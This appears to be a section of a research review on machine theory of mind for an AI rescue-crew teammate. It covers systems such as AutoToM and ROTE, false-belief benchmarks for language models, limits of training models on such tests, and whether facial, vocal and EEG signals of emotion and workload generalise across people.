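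Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM with GPT-4o as its language model on five sets of questions, without adapting it to each set. The last column shows results for the same system using variables that people chose for each set.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with variables chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi: where people think objects are | 77.0% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| BigToM: short everyday stories | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
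| MMToM-QA: long household scenes | 44.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| MuMA-ToM: people interacting at home | 63.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about other people's beliefs | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

Choosing its own variables lowered the system's average score by less than two percentage points. When the researchers made it use one standard set of variables everywhere, its average fell to 72.0%, and its score on MuMA-ToM fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. When it could not add variables to its first proposal, it averaged 76.9%.

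The gain was smallest on BigToM, whose stories are the most open-ended of the five. Gemini 2.0 Pro, another language model of the time, scored 86.3% there by answering directly. *AutoToM* (2025), the version published later that year, reports in its abstract that the system also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

AutoToM is less open-ended than its results may suggest. At each moment, it chooses among 30 combinations of a few kinds of variable, which don't include fatigue or habit. The tests also provided answer options that always included the right one. An AI teammate would have to come up with "she believes the floor is unsafe" without being given a list.

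### Habits as short programs

The medic whose service trains her to walk the whole corridor before treating anyone is following a routine. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such routines as short computer programs. One hypothesis about the medic might be the program "walk to the end of the corridor, turn round, then treat the nearest casualty".

The ROTE system receives a record of a person's actions and their surroundings at each step. A language model writes 30 Python programs that might produce this behaviour. Each program's starting weight, or prior, is the probability the language model assigned to its text. At each step, ROTE multiplies the program's weight by 1 − ε if it predicted the right action and by ε / (number of actions − 1) if it did not, where ε allows for occasional lapses. ROTE can replace programs that fit badly, and it predicts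 the next action by a weighted vote of the programs.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A right prediction then contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.02, so each extra mistake makes a program 45 times less likely. If one program predicts 18 of 20 actions correctly and another predicts 15, and their priors are equal, the odds favour the first by 45³ to 1, or about 91,000 to 1.

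Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where ten scripted agents patrolled walls or moved blocks. Ten people also acted out their own interpretations of these scripts. Another test used simulated helpers doing household chores. The table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly, with whichever of three small language models worked best for that method.

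| What the method predicted | Random guessing | Language model alone | AutoToM | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 17% | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| People, several steps ahead | 17% | 18% | 16% | 33% |
| Household helpers, one step ahead | 5% | 33% | 5% | 54% |

AutoToM's scores here are poor evidence against its approach. It scored zero with two of the three language models, so its steps probably broke down before it could make sensible predictions.

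ROTE predicted people's next action as well as human observers did. The observers were better at predicting behaviour with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns. The people in the recordings were following instructions based on scripts, which suits ROTE because it looks for scripts.

To test transfer, the researchers let ROTE watch a scripted agent for 20 steps, moved the agent to a different grid, and had ROTE predict its next ten actions. ROTE used the programs it had already written, without updating their weights. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of every alternative. This supports the claim that a routine can carry over to a new place, at least for simulated agents that follow one exactly.

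ROTE predicts only actions. Jha and colleagues suggest that a program's internal states may function as beliefs, if having a belief means being disposed to act in a certain way, but they have not tested whether these states match how people reason about minds. A program that makes the medic walk past a door could describe her equally well whether she thinks the room is empty or knows about the casualty, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

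### The right answer may never come up

The system can raise a goal's probability only after proposing that goal. In one Block Words scenario, someone spelled "chump" in a way that made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. The exhaustive method gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step. Most people, and the propose-and-check program with two candidates, didn't propose it until the twelfth and last step. The system could fail to consider a medic's unusual reason in the same way.

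Checking can make up for some weakness in the proposals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced their proposer with a cruder one that completed any tower of blocks, whether or not the person had just worked on it. With 50 candidates from the cruder proposer, checking raised the average probability of the right word from 0.070 to 0.160. The better proposer reached 0.176 with checking. In ROTE, the choice of language model mattered more, even with the same checking step. ROTE predicted 48% of the scripted agents' actions with a 16-billion-parameter coding model and 31% with a general-purpose model of the same size.

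AutoToM's search for certainty does not solve this problem, because omitting the true explanation can make a model's answer more certain. When the medic said "Leave this one", the three original explanations had probabilities of 0.86, 0.10 and 0.03. Under AutoToM's formula, with one hidden variable, they would give a utility of about −0.50, high enough for the system to stop. Adding her real reason, "room unsafe", spreads the probability out and lowers the utility to about −0.98, so the rule would favour the list without it.

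A system can also get candidate goals from what people say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD, an earlier method that keeps a list of goals in ordinary language and adds or removes goals as the conversation continues. For each goal, a language model plays a user who has it, and the system checks how well that goal explains what the real user said.

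Translation creates a separate risk, because errors enter before the inference starts. NIPE can reject code that doesn't run, but code that runs can still encode a wrong rule. If the crew leader says that tape across a door means "unsafe" and the system encodes it as "already searched", the planner would draw precise conclusions from a false rule. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their translation step is not Bayesian, so the final probabilities do not include the chance of a mistranslation.

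In one version of ROTE, the language model first summarised the observations in words and then wrote programs from the summary. This made little difference in the grid world, but in the household test it cut accuracy from 54% to 16%, probably because the summaries left out details the programs needed. Even in the grid world, one summary described an agent on a regular patrol as exploring at random.

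Propose-and-check also takes time and computing power. AutoToM made about 30 calls to its language model and used about 11,300 tokens (pieces of text) per question. Using every moment of each story raised this to about 50 calls and 21,600 tokens and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, possibly because it included irrelevant details. Discarding unlikely hypotheses early saved about a third of the tokens with almost no effect on accuracy. ROTE is slow at first because it has to write its programs, but it can then run them quickly for many predictions. It would therefore be better suited to predicting the actions of a medic with a steady routine than those of one whose situation changes every minute.

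*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does much of this work during training. A language model writes a separate probabilistic program for each scenario, which specifies the hidden factors, the observations and the links between them. The program calculates a posterior, and the researchers train a language model on the full set of probabilities. Training brings the model's own probabilities closer to the program's.

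The method covers uncertain reasoning in general, not only mental states. An AI teammate that used it could answer without building a program each time, but it would lose the explicit check when it makes a decision. If the training programs left out unsafe floors, the model would learn to give confident answers that don't account for them.

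## Do language models infer mental states beyond the tests they know?

In the previous section's systems, a language model proposed goals or translated rules, and a separate calculation compared how well the goals fitted a person's behaviour. An AI teammate would be simpler to build if it could describe the scene to a language model and ask what the medic believes. Early results made this look promising. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski reported that large models could solve false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne.

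The same year, Ullman (2023) found that models failed after trivial changes to such stories. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) argued in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that models may succeed through shortcuts, such as accidental links between a story's wording and the answer. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

Altering the stories is revealing because the originals appear in many books and papers, so a model may have learned their answers. Suppose Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. Nearly every sentence stays the same, but Sally now knows that the marble is in the box. A model that has only learned that Sally looks where she left the marble will still answer "basket". The glass-fronted rooms in the medic example similarly change what the medic can see but little else.

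### A violin and four containers

Recent models handle at least some altered stories easily. A study by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses four containers instead of two. Alice puts her violin in the blue container and goes outside. Beth moves it to another container, then rearranges all four so that a different one stands where the blue one was. The model has to state the chance that Alice will look first in each container. Only some versions of the story specify which container now holds the violin.

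GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced with newer models, put about 100% on the blue container in every version. Two older models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini put 12–35% on blue because it estimated where the violin might be instead of where Alice believed it was. GPT-4o put 43% on blue when the story did not name the violin's new container and about 77% when it did. Some of its wrong answers put everything on the container that now stood where the blue one had been, as if Alice had remembered the place and not the container.

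In the original experiment, which Birch and Bloom published in 2007, adults gave a 59–71% chance that Alice would look in the blue container. Knowing which container held the violin raised their estimate that she would look there by 11 percentage points, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. The estimate rose by a further 15 points if that container stood where the blue one had been.

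Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict what the average person would answer. GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for blue, which was too high. In roughly half of its written reasoning, it cited research findings, such as 80–90% of people choosing the original container. But the studies behind such figures typically used two containers, so GPT-5 was applying a result from the familiar test to a different test.

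This error could matter if a crew's leader doesn't mention the casualty, wrongly assuming that the medic already knows. An AI teammate that expects the leader to judge the medic's knowledge correctly would have no reason to step in.

### Bringing a belief about

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual task. They gave each model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and the model had to act to produce those beliefs. It could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their state, but it couldn't persuade anyone by talking. To give Sally her false belief, for example, a model could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move the marble.

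The researchers combined 120 goals with five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Some tasks required a belief about another character's belief, and some combined up to three goals. For comparison, 40 people recruited online passed two simple screening tasks, then did 15 of the tasks each by clicking and dragging.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary test, with questions about a story that led to the same beliefs. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each format, calculated from the paper's counts.

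| Model | Answering questions | Bringing the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions best but brought about the right beliefs in only a third of the tasks. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 tasks but succeeded in 74 of those when it had to act. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that training models to act may have made them better at problems that call for action. A developer who ranked the four stronger models by their question scores would have put GPT-5 last.

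GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants, who scored between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, its pass rate over all 600 tasks varied more between settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. Slater and colleagues suggest this may be because models rely more on associations between words than on one general ability. The evidence is weak because, with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone would produce a spread of 3 to 4 points at GPT-5's pass rate.

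The characters also made these tasks easier, because they went wherever the model sent them and did nothing else. A medic, by contrast, may ignore an instruction or notice something on her own.

Games against an opponent that adapts are less predictable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 150 rounds of a game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that accounted for how its choices would influence the player. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less.

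These three models earned more when the researchers had them predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so a better understanding of the opponent can hardly explain why those two earned more. Models and people who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so asking the models for predictions may have helped by making their own moves harder to predict. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned to different depths and did better than people did.

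### The same problem with fruit and with films

A person who understands why someone would cross a room for an apple should also understand why someone would wait for a film. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's inferences carry over in this way, using two small worlds with different contents but the same logic.

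In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. He should open the box unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds fruit he likes.

In the second world, Jason is at a film festival in a country whose language he doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. If Jason likes only romances and believes the earlier film is an action film and the later one a romance, he should wait, just as in the first world he should walk to the basket if he likes only apples and believes they are there.

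Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each world, and recorded the probability it gave to each action. They also gave it the action and some of the facts and had it infer the missing beliefs or desires. They then compared its probabilities in matching cases, which should show a correlation close to 1 if it applied one theory of behaviour to both worlds.

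| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's inferences about Jason's taste in fruit therefore account for about 3% of the variation in its inferences about his taste in films. For beliefs, the share is about 61%.

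Within each world, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a model of rational planning than with simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. A developer who tested it in only one world would therefore have thought it competent.

GPT-4o's answers were also inconsistent within each world. If it explains an action by a mental state, it should also predict that action when given that mental state. For instance, if it says Jason walked to the basket because he likes oranges, it should predict that a Jason who likes oranges would walk there, given the same beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations and predictions fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single theory would produce.

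The two worlds may be less equivalent than they look. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible observer might be less sure that Jason would wait. The study compared GPT-4o with rules for rational behaviour rather than with people, so it doesn't show how closely people's answers would match across the worlds. The easy option is the right prediction in 85% of cases, so the correlation for actions depends heavily on the few cases where Jason should walk or wait. These objections explain the low correlation for desires less well, since a like or dislike should be equally easy to infer in matching cases.

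The more serious limitation is the model's age. The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024. They expect other language models to have the same weakness, but GPT-5 has since solved the violin story that GPT-4o often got wrong. This doesn't show that GPT-5 applies one theory to both worlds, because GPT-4o also did well in each world taken alone. Finding out whether a newer model does so would require testing it in both.

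### Training on the tests

Developers can also try to teach a model about beliefs by training it on the tests. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the training program rewards correct answers.

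One of their training sets was Hi-ToM, a collection of stories in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. A first-order question is about where one character thinks an object is. A fourth-order question nests four beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Training on first- to third-order questions raised the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44.4% to 82.9%.

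The gain didn't carry over to OpenToM, a test with longer stories that the researchers had kept out of training. They trained seven models on different combinations of three other tests, and the models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

The benefit of training disappeared even when the material was familiar and only the kind of question was new. FANToM tests whether a model can track what people believe as they join and leave a conversation. Training a model on FANToM's either-or questions raised its accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when Sarangi and Salam asked the trained model to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, its accuracy was 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. If the model had learned to track what each person had heard, it could have used that to answer both kinds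 of question.

The results for different levels of nesting in Hi-ToM also look suspicious.

| Questions used in training | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

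Fourth-order questions would be harder for anyone who worked through the beliefs one at a time, because more steps could go wrong. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time. But the model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, although it had never trained on them. The model trained only on fourth-order questions became much worse at first-order ones, which should be the easiest part of the same skill.

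Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited patterns in the stories, which a program generates from templates. They don't identify the patterns, but the tangerine question suggests one. The question names four of the story's five characters, and the right answer is where the tangerine was when the first of those four left the room for good. The more characters a question names, the more likely one of them left early, so a rule such as "choose an early location" would work better on more deeply nested questions, though it wouldn't help a medic's teammate.

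### Why another team found transfer

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that similar training did improve scores on other tests. They trained 0.5 to 7 billion parameter models from the same family on Hi-ToM-style stories and ExploreToM, another set of stories about what characters have witnessed. One of Sarangi and Salam's seven models had the same starting point and was trained on the same two kinds of story, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

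| Study | Test | What was new | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Fourth-order questions | One more level of nesting | 28.8% | 82.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | ToMi | Another set of stories about moved objects | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | ExploreToM, rewritten | The same kind of plot in fuller prose | 45.4% | 74.8% |
| Sarangi and Salam | OpenToM | Longer stories and more kinds of question | 59.2% | 61.2% |
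| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | Conversations instead of stories | 27.0% | 24.0% |

The two studies' results are compatible because their tests differed in how closely they resembled the training material. The ToMi stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's, with characters who enter and leave rooms while someone moves an object from one container to another. Lu and colleagues didn't test their models on OpenToM or FANToM, where Sarangi and Salam found little or no gain. Sarangi and Salam's model didn't improve even on a familiar type of question, OpenToM's first-order questions about where a character thinks an object is. It scored 79.0% on these both before and after training.

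Lu and colleagues doubt that the higher scores reflect reasoning about beliefs. Their smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%, but its written reasoning often just repeated the answer or the format of the prompt. They also trained models to reproduce correct answers without reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM, compared with 83.3% after reinforcement learning, but it lost almost all its ability to solve maths problems.

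A 7-billion-parameter variant built for long texts gives some evidence on the other side. After reinforcement learning, it kept track of who had seen what over several scenes. When the researchers gave its reasoning on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the last sentence of the reasoning, which often stated the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model had therefore learned to write useful reasoning about the stories, but these results don't show whether it would do the same for a conversation or a rescue.

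### Right answers and missing beliefs

A correct answer about one belief can hide mistakes about others. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but when it has to write out everyone's beliefs, it gets Bob's belief about Alice wrong. Bob did not see the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box. If Bob and Alice were on a rescue crew, the correct answer would help an AI teammate predict where Bob will search, but the mistake would mislead it about what Bob thinks he needs to tell Alice.

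The benchmark has 895 stories. Models first list the characters' relevant beliefs and then label each one, for instance as true or false and as private or shared. The best model scored 61.6% at listing beliefs, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. The best labelling accuracy was 86.0%. Models had particular trouble working out which character had access to which information.

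These scores depend on an answer key that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the full benchmark. Before that, Bawatneh and colleagues had compared candidate models on 21 stories annotated by people. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements about which beliefs are relevant, since listing beliefs is open-ended.

A model may also identify mental states correctly but fail to use them to predict how a conversation continues. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on excerpts from real counselling, emotional support and persuasion conversations. Given an excerpt and four options, most models correctly identified what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. The models then had to pick the most fitting continuation of the conversation using only a description of the speaker's mental state. Most scored near or below 25%, the level expected from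 guessing.

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in any of these studies, was the exception. It scored about 83%, which shows that a language model can do well on the second task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before answering but scored lower, so that ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

A human expert got all 20 items right, which Yadav and colleagues see as evidence of a large gap between people and machines. But someone who is right 90% of the time would get all 20 right about one time in eight, so the gap between an expert and Gemini 3 Pro may be small. The task is also artificial, since an AI teammate would normally remember the conversation. Still, it rules out the shortcut of choosing the continuation that stays closest to the topic. Models improved steadily as the researchers restored more of the conversation.

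### What a high score is worth

As with any other cue, the strength of a test result as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to track beliefs or use shortcuts. If a model that tracks beliefs has a 95% chance of passing a familiar story test, and one that uses shortcuts has an 80% chance, a pass raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs only from 50% to 54%. A failure lowers it to 20%. So once nearly every new model passes a test, another pass is weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs, though a failure is still a warning.

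Now suppose the developer tests the model in two matched worlds, like those with the fruit and the films. If a model that tracks beliefs has an 80% chance of giving consistent answers, and one that uses shortcuts has a 10% chance, a pass raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs to 89%. All these percentages are invented, but they show why one test with an unfamiliar design can provide more evidence than many familiar ones. The advantage may not last, because later models can learn from published tests, as GPT-5 had apparently learned from research on two containers.

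Developers of the AI teammate could therefore write paired versions of the corridor scene. One pair would differ only in whether the doors are wooden or glass, which should change the model's estimate of whether the medic has seen the casualty. Another pair would change the building from an office to a hospital, which should leave the estimate the same. A model that relied on associations between words might fail either pair. The developers would also need pairs that test inferences about goals, since GPT-4o's inferences about desires carried over far less well than those about beliefs.

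Even a perfect result on such pairs would show only part of what an AI teammate needs to be able to do. The violin story states that Alice went outside before Beth moved the violin. In the corridor, the AI teammate has to work out from a shaking helmet camera whether the medic looked through the glass.

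## Do faces, voices and bodily signals mean the same across people and settings?

Besides following the medic's movements and words, the AI teammate can sometimes see her face through a colleague's helmet camera, and it can hear her tone of voice over the radio. The crew could also wear heart-rate straps, or caps that record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Developers use such signals mainly to estimate emotion, stress and workload.

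Most of these systems work in three steps. A sensor records a signal. Software reduces the signal to features, such as the pitch of a voice, the movement of facial muscles or the strength of brain activity in several frequency bands. A classifier trained on labelled examples then turns the features into a label such as "angry" or "high workload". Many newer systems learn the features and the classifier together but still depend on labelled examples.

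| Where the label comes from | What the classifier learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion an actor was told to show | How actors portray an emotion | People who show it differently or not at all |
| Listeners or viewers | What observers think someone feels | Feelings that observers overlook |
| The person's own report | What people say they feel | Feelings that people misjudge or hide |
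| The difficulty of the task | How signals differ between easy and hard tasks | An expert who finds the hard task easy |

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings together 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. Of the 28 acted collections, 24 are labelled only with the emotion the speaker was supposed to express. The seven collections of natural speech come from podcasts, television and online media, and are labelled only with the emotion listeners heard. A developer who moves from acted to natural speech therefore also changes what counts as a correct answer.

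Where several listeners labelled a clip, the benchmark can keep all their votes as shares, such as 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0.2 neutral.

Research on faces has a similar problem because most of the faces it uses are posed, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. Posed faces can show how observers react to an expression, but not how accurately they judge what someone feels.

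### How often do angry people scowl?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression. An observer can infer anger from a scowl only if angry people usually scowl ("reliability" in the review's terms) and people who are not angry rarely do ("specificity").

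The review's main evidence on reliability is a summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% across individual emotions. Barrett puts the figure for scowling in anger at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science article *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. These numbers may be too high, because an earlier version of the summary also counted partial expressions, such as a lowered brow, and the results for complete expressions were lower.

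Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Barrett notes that people also scowl when concentrating. To see why this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance the medic is angry, and she scowls 25% of the time when she is.

| How often she scowls when not angry | Chance she is angry if she scowls | Chance she is angry if she does not |
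|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 22% | 8% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% |

An AI teammate that has data only on how often angry people scowl cannot tell which row applies. The last row, where a scowl is an ambiguous cue, may well apply to a medic bent over a wound. The last column also shows that a calm face is weak evidence against anger, since most angry people are not scowling at any given moment.

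The social setting changes expressions too. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for a smile that raises the cheeks as well as the lips, which many people take as a sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study smiled this way, all of them while interacting with someone. In the second study, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

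Actors vary in how they express the same emotion, even when given a detailed situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to written scenarios for 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Observers also judged the same photographs differently after reading the scenarios.

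### The case for shared expressions

Other researchers argue that facial movements carry much the same meaning across cultures. Some of their best evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed the reactions of people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 videos. Participants reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. The facial movements a video evoked across viewers predicted their average experience of it very accurately. The movements largely meant the same thing in each culture, although many expressions in Japan were subtler. This evidence is stronger than evidence from posed photographs, because people were reacting to something and the researchers did not limit them to six emotions.

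People in different countries also share ideas about what an emotion should look like. Barrett and colleagues find moderate to strong evidence of common poses for anger, fear and surprise in studies of students from Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. In an older study, members of the remote Fore people of Papua New Guinea posed emotions, and American students labeled each pose with one of six words. The students were right 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 18% for fear, about what they would get by guessing.

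Some expressions also mean different things in different places. According to Barrett and colleagues, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and the Maori of New Zealand interpret the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners associate with fear as a threat. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in remote, small-scale societies.

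The video study and Barrett's review conflict less than they seem to, because averages across many people can be informative even when a single face is not. Suppose 25% of viewers scowl at an annoying video and 10% at a dull one. With 100 viewers, researchers would expect about 25 scowls for the first and 10 for the second, and could nearly always tell the videos apart. With one viewer, a scowl is only 2.5 times as likely for the annoying video, and most viewers would not scowl at either. The video study also reports that expressions varied widely between individuals. An AI teammate has to judge one medic at one moment, so Barrett's caution applies to it even if facial movements have a shared meaning.

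### Voices from another corpus

Zhang, Chou and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, to recognize emotions in each speech corpus and tested it on other clips from the same corpus. Its macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights every emotion equally, averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech but only 40.1 on natural speech. More data did not remove the difficulty. The corpora on which it scored below 40 included a podcast collection of about 213,000 clips.

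The gap is partly due to differences in the labels and in the number of emotions to choose from. Qwen2-Audio is also fairly small, at about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

A harder test is to train a system on one corpus and test it on another. *SETEAB* (2026) ran this test on every pairing of four English corpora: two of scripted speech, one of acted dialogue and one from television. Its system averaged 37.5% accuracy, the highest of the four systems compared, and came first in 7 of the 12 pairings. An AI teammate trained on recordings of actors could therefore misjudge most of what it hears on a rescue crew's radio.

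*M4SER* (2025) reports a much better result for a system that combines several kinds of input. After training on television dialogue, it averaged 75.9% across four emotions in acted conversations, where guessing would score 25%. But the researchers dropped the emotions the two corpora did not share and used 30% of the new corpus to tune the system's settings. A developer would need recordings from the new crew to do the same, so this approach would not work for a system that has to be deployed on the first day.

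### Brain signals from a new person

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of methods, explains that large neural networks tend to learn the obvious features of each person's brain signals instead of the subtler patterns related to the task. A poorly designed test can give them higher scores for doing this.

Suppose 20 medics each provide 100 recordings. Ten of them report high stress every time and the other ten never do. A developer shuffles the 2,000 recordings, trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. A classifier that has learned only to recognise each medic and match them to a label can score 100%. It will be right only about half the time on medics who weren't in the training data.

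Random splits can also inflate scores when each person's workload varies. Researchers often cut a long recording into clips of a few seconds. If someone does the hard task in one block, a test clip from that block will closely resemble the training clips on either side of it. The classifier can then label the test clip correctly without having learned anything about workload in general.

The usual solution is to test on someone left out of the training data. With 20 medics, the developer trains on 19, tests on the other, and repeats this until each medic has been the test person. Zhang, Chou and colleagues used different speakers for training and testing in most of their speech corpora, but not in those with fewer than four speakers or with emotions very unevenly spread across speakers. Familiar voices may therefore have raised some of their scores for acted speech. If a crew never changes,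 testing on familiar people is fair, but the test recordings should come from a later day than the training recordings.

Developers also need to keep the test person's data out of training and the choice of settings. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) used five people who had each completed all 90 trials. One served for the final test and another for choosing the model's settings, which gave 20 possible pairs, and neither contributed training data. The study measured success by the correlation between estimated and actual workload, which shows whether the two rise and fall together. A system that rated every trial far too high could still score perfectly. An AI teammate that used those estimates to hold back messages above a certain workload would hold back too many.

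*ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) tested its classifier on one person at a time, each excluded from training, using two public datasets and one of air traffic controllers. It represents the brain as a network of connected regions and trains the classifier to favor connections that are consistent across people with the same workload. This improved the macro-F1 score for unfamiliar people by an average of 5.15% over earlier methods, and by 6.34% at most. The gain is useful but modest, and comparing methods does not measure how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from familiar people to new ones.

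Changing the task can also change what a bodily signal means. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge which parts of the scalp are informative within a single task or dataset, so the results may not hold for another. Similarly, a heart-signal classifier trained on people doing mental arithmetic at a desk could mistake a medic's climb up the stairs for mental strain.

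### What calibration and context add

The simplest remedy is to compare each person with her own baseline. Suppose two medics have resting heart rates of 55 and 80, and during an exercise their rates rise to 85 and 92. An alarm set at 90 would go off only for the second medic, although her rate has risen by 12 beats and the first medic's by 30. An alarm set at 20 beats above rest would go off only for the first. This method requires a resting measurement from each person, and one taken at the start of a night shift may be out of date by the end.

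Domain adaptation adjusts a trained system to new conditions, for example by making the features from a new person resemble those from the people it was trained on. *CDBG* (2026) notes that this also requires data from the new person. Subject-independent methods, such as the one in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, use only data from the original participants and are designed to ignore differences between them. They suit a medic who joins the crew that morning and has no time to make the few recordings that calibration requires.

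Neither remedy helps much when the signal itself is ambiguous, so the system needs context. For a medic who also scowls 10% of the time when she is not angry, a scowl raised the chance of anger from 10% to 22%. If the system knows that a colleague has just dropped her equipment, the chance is already 40% before she scowls, and the scowl raises it to 63%.

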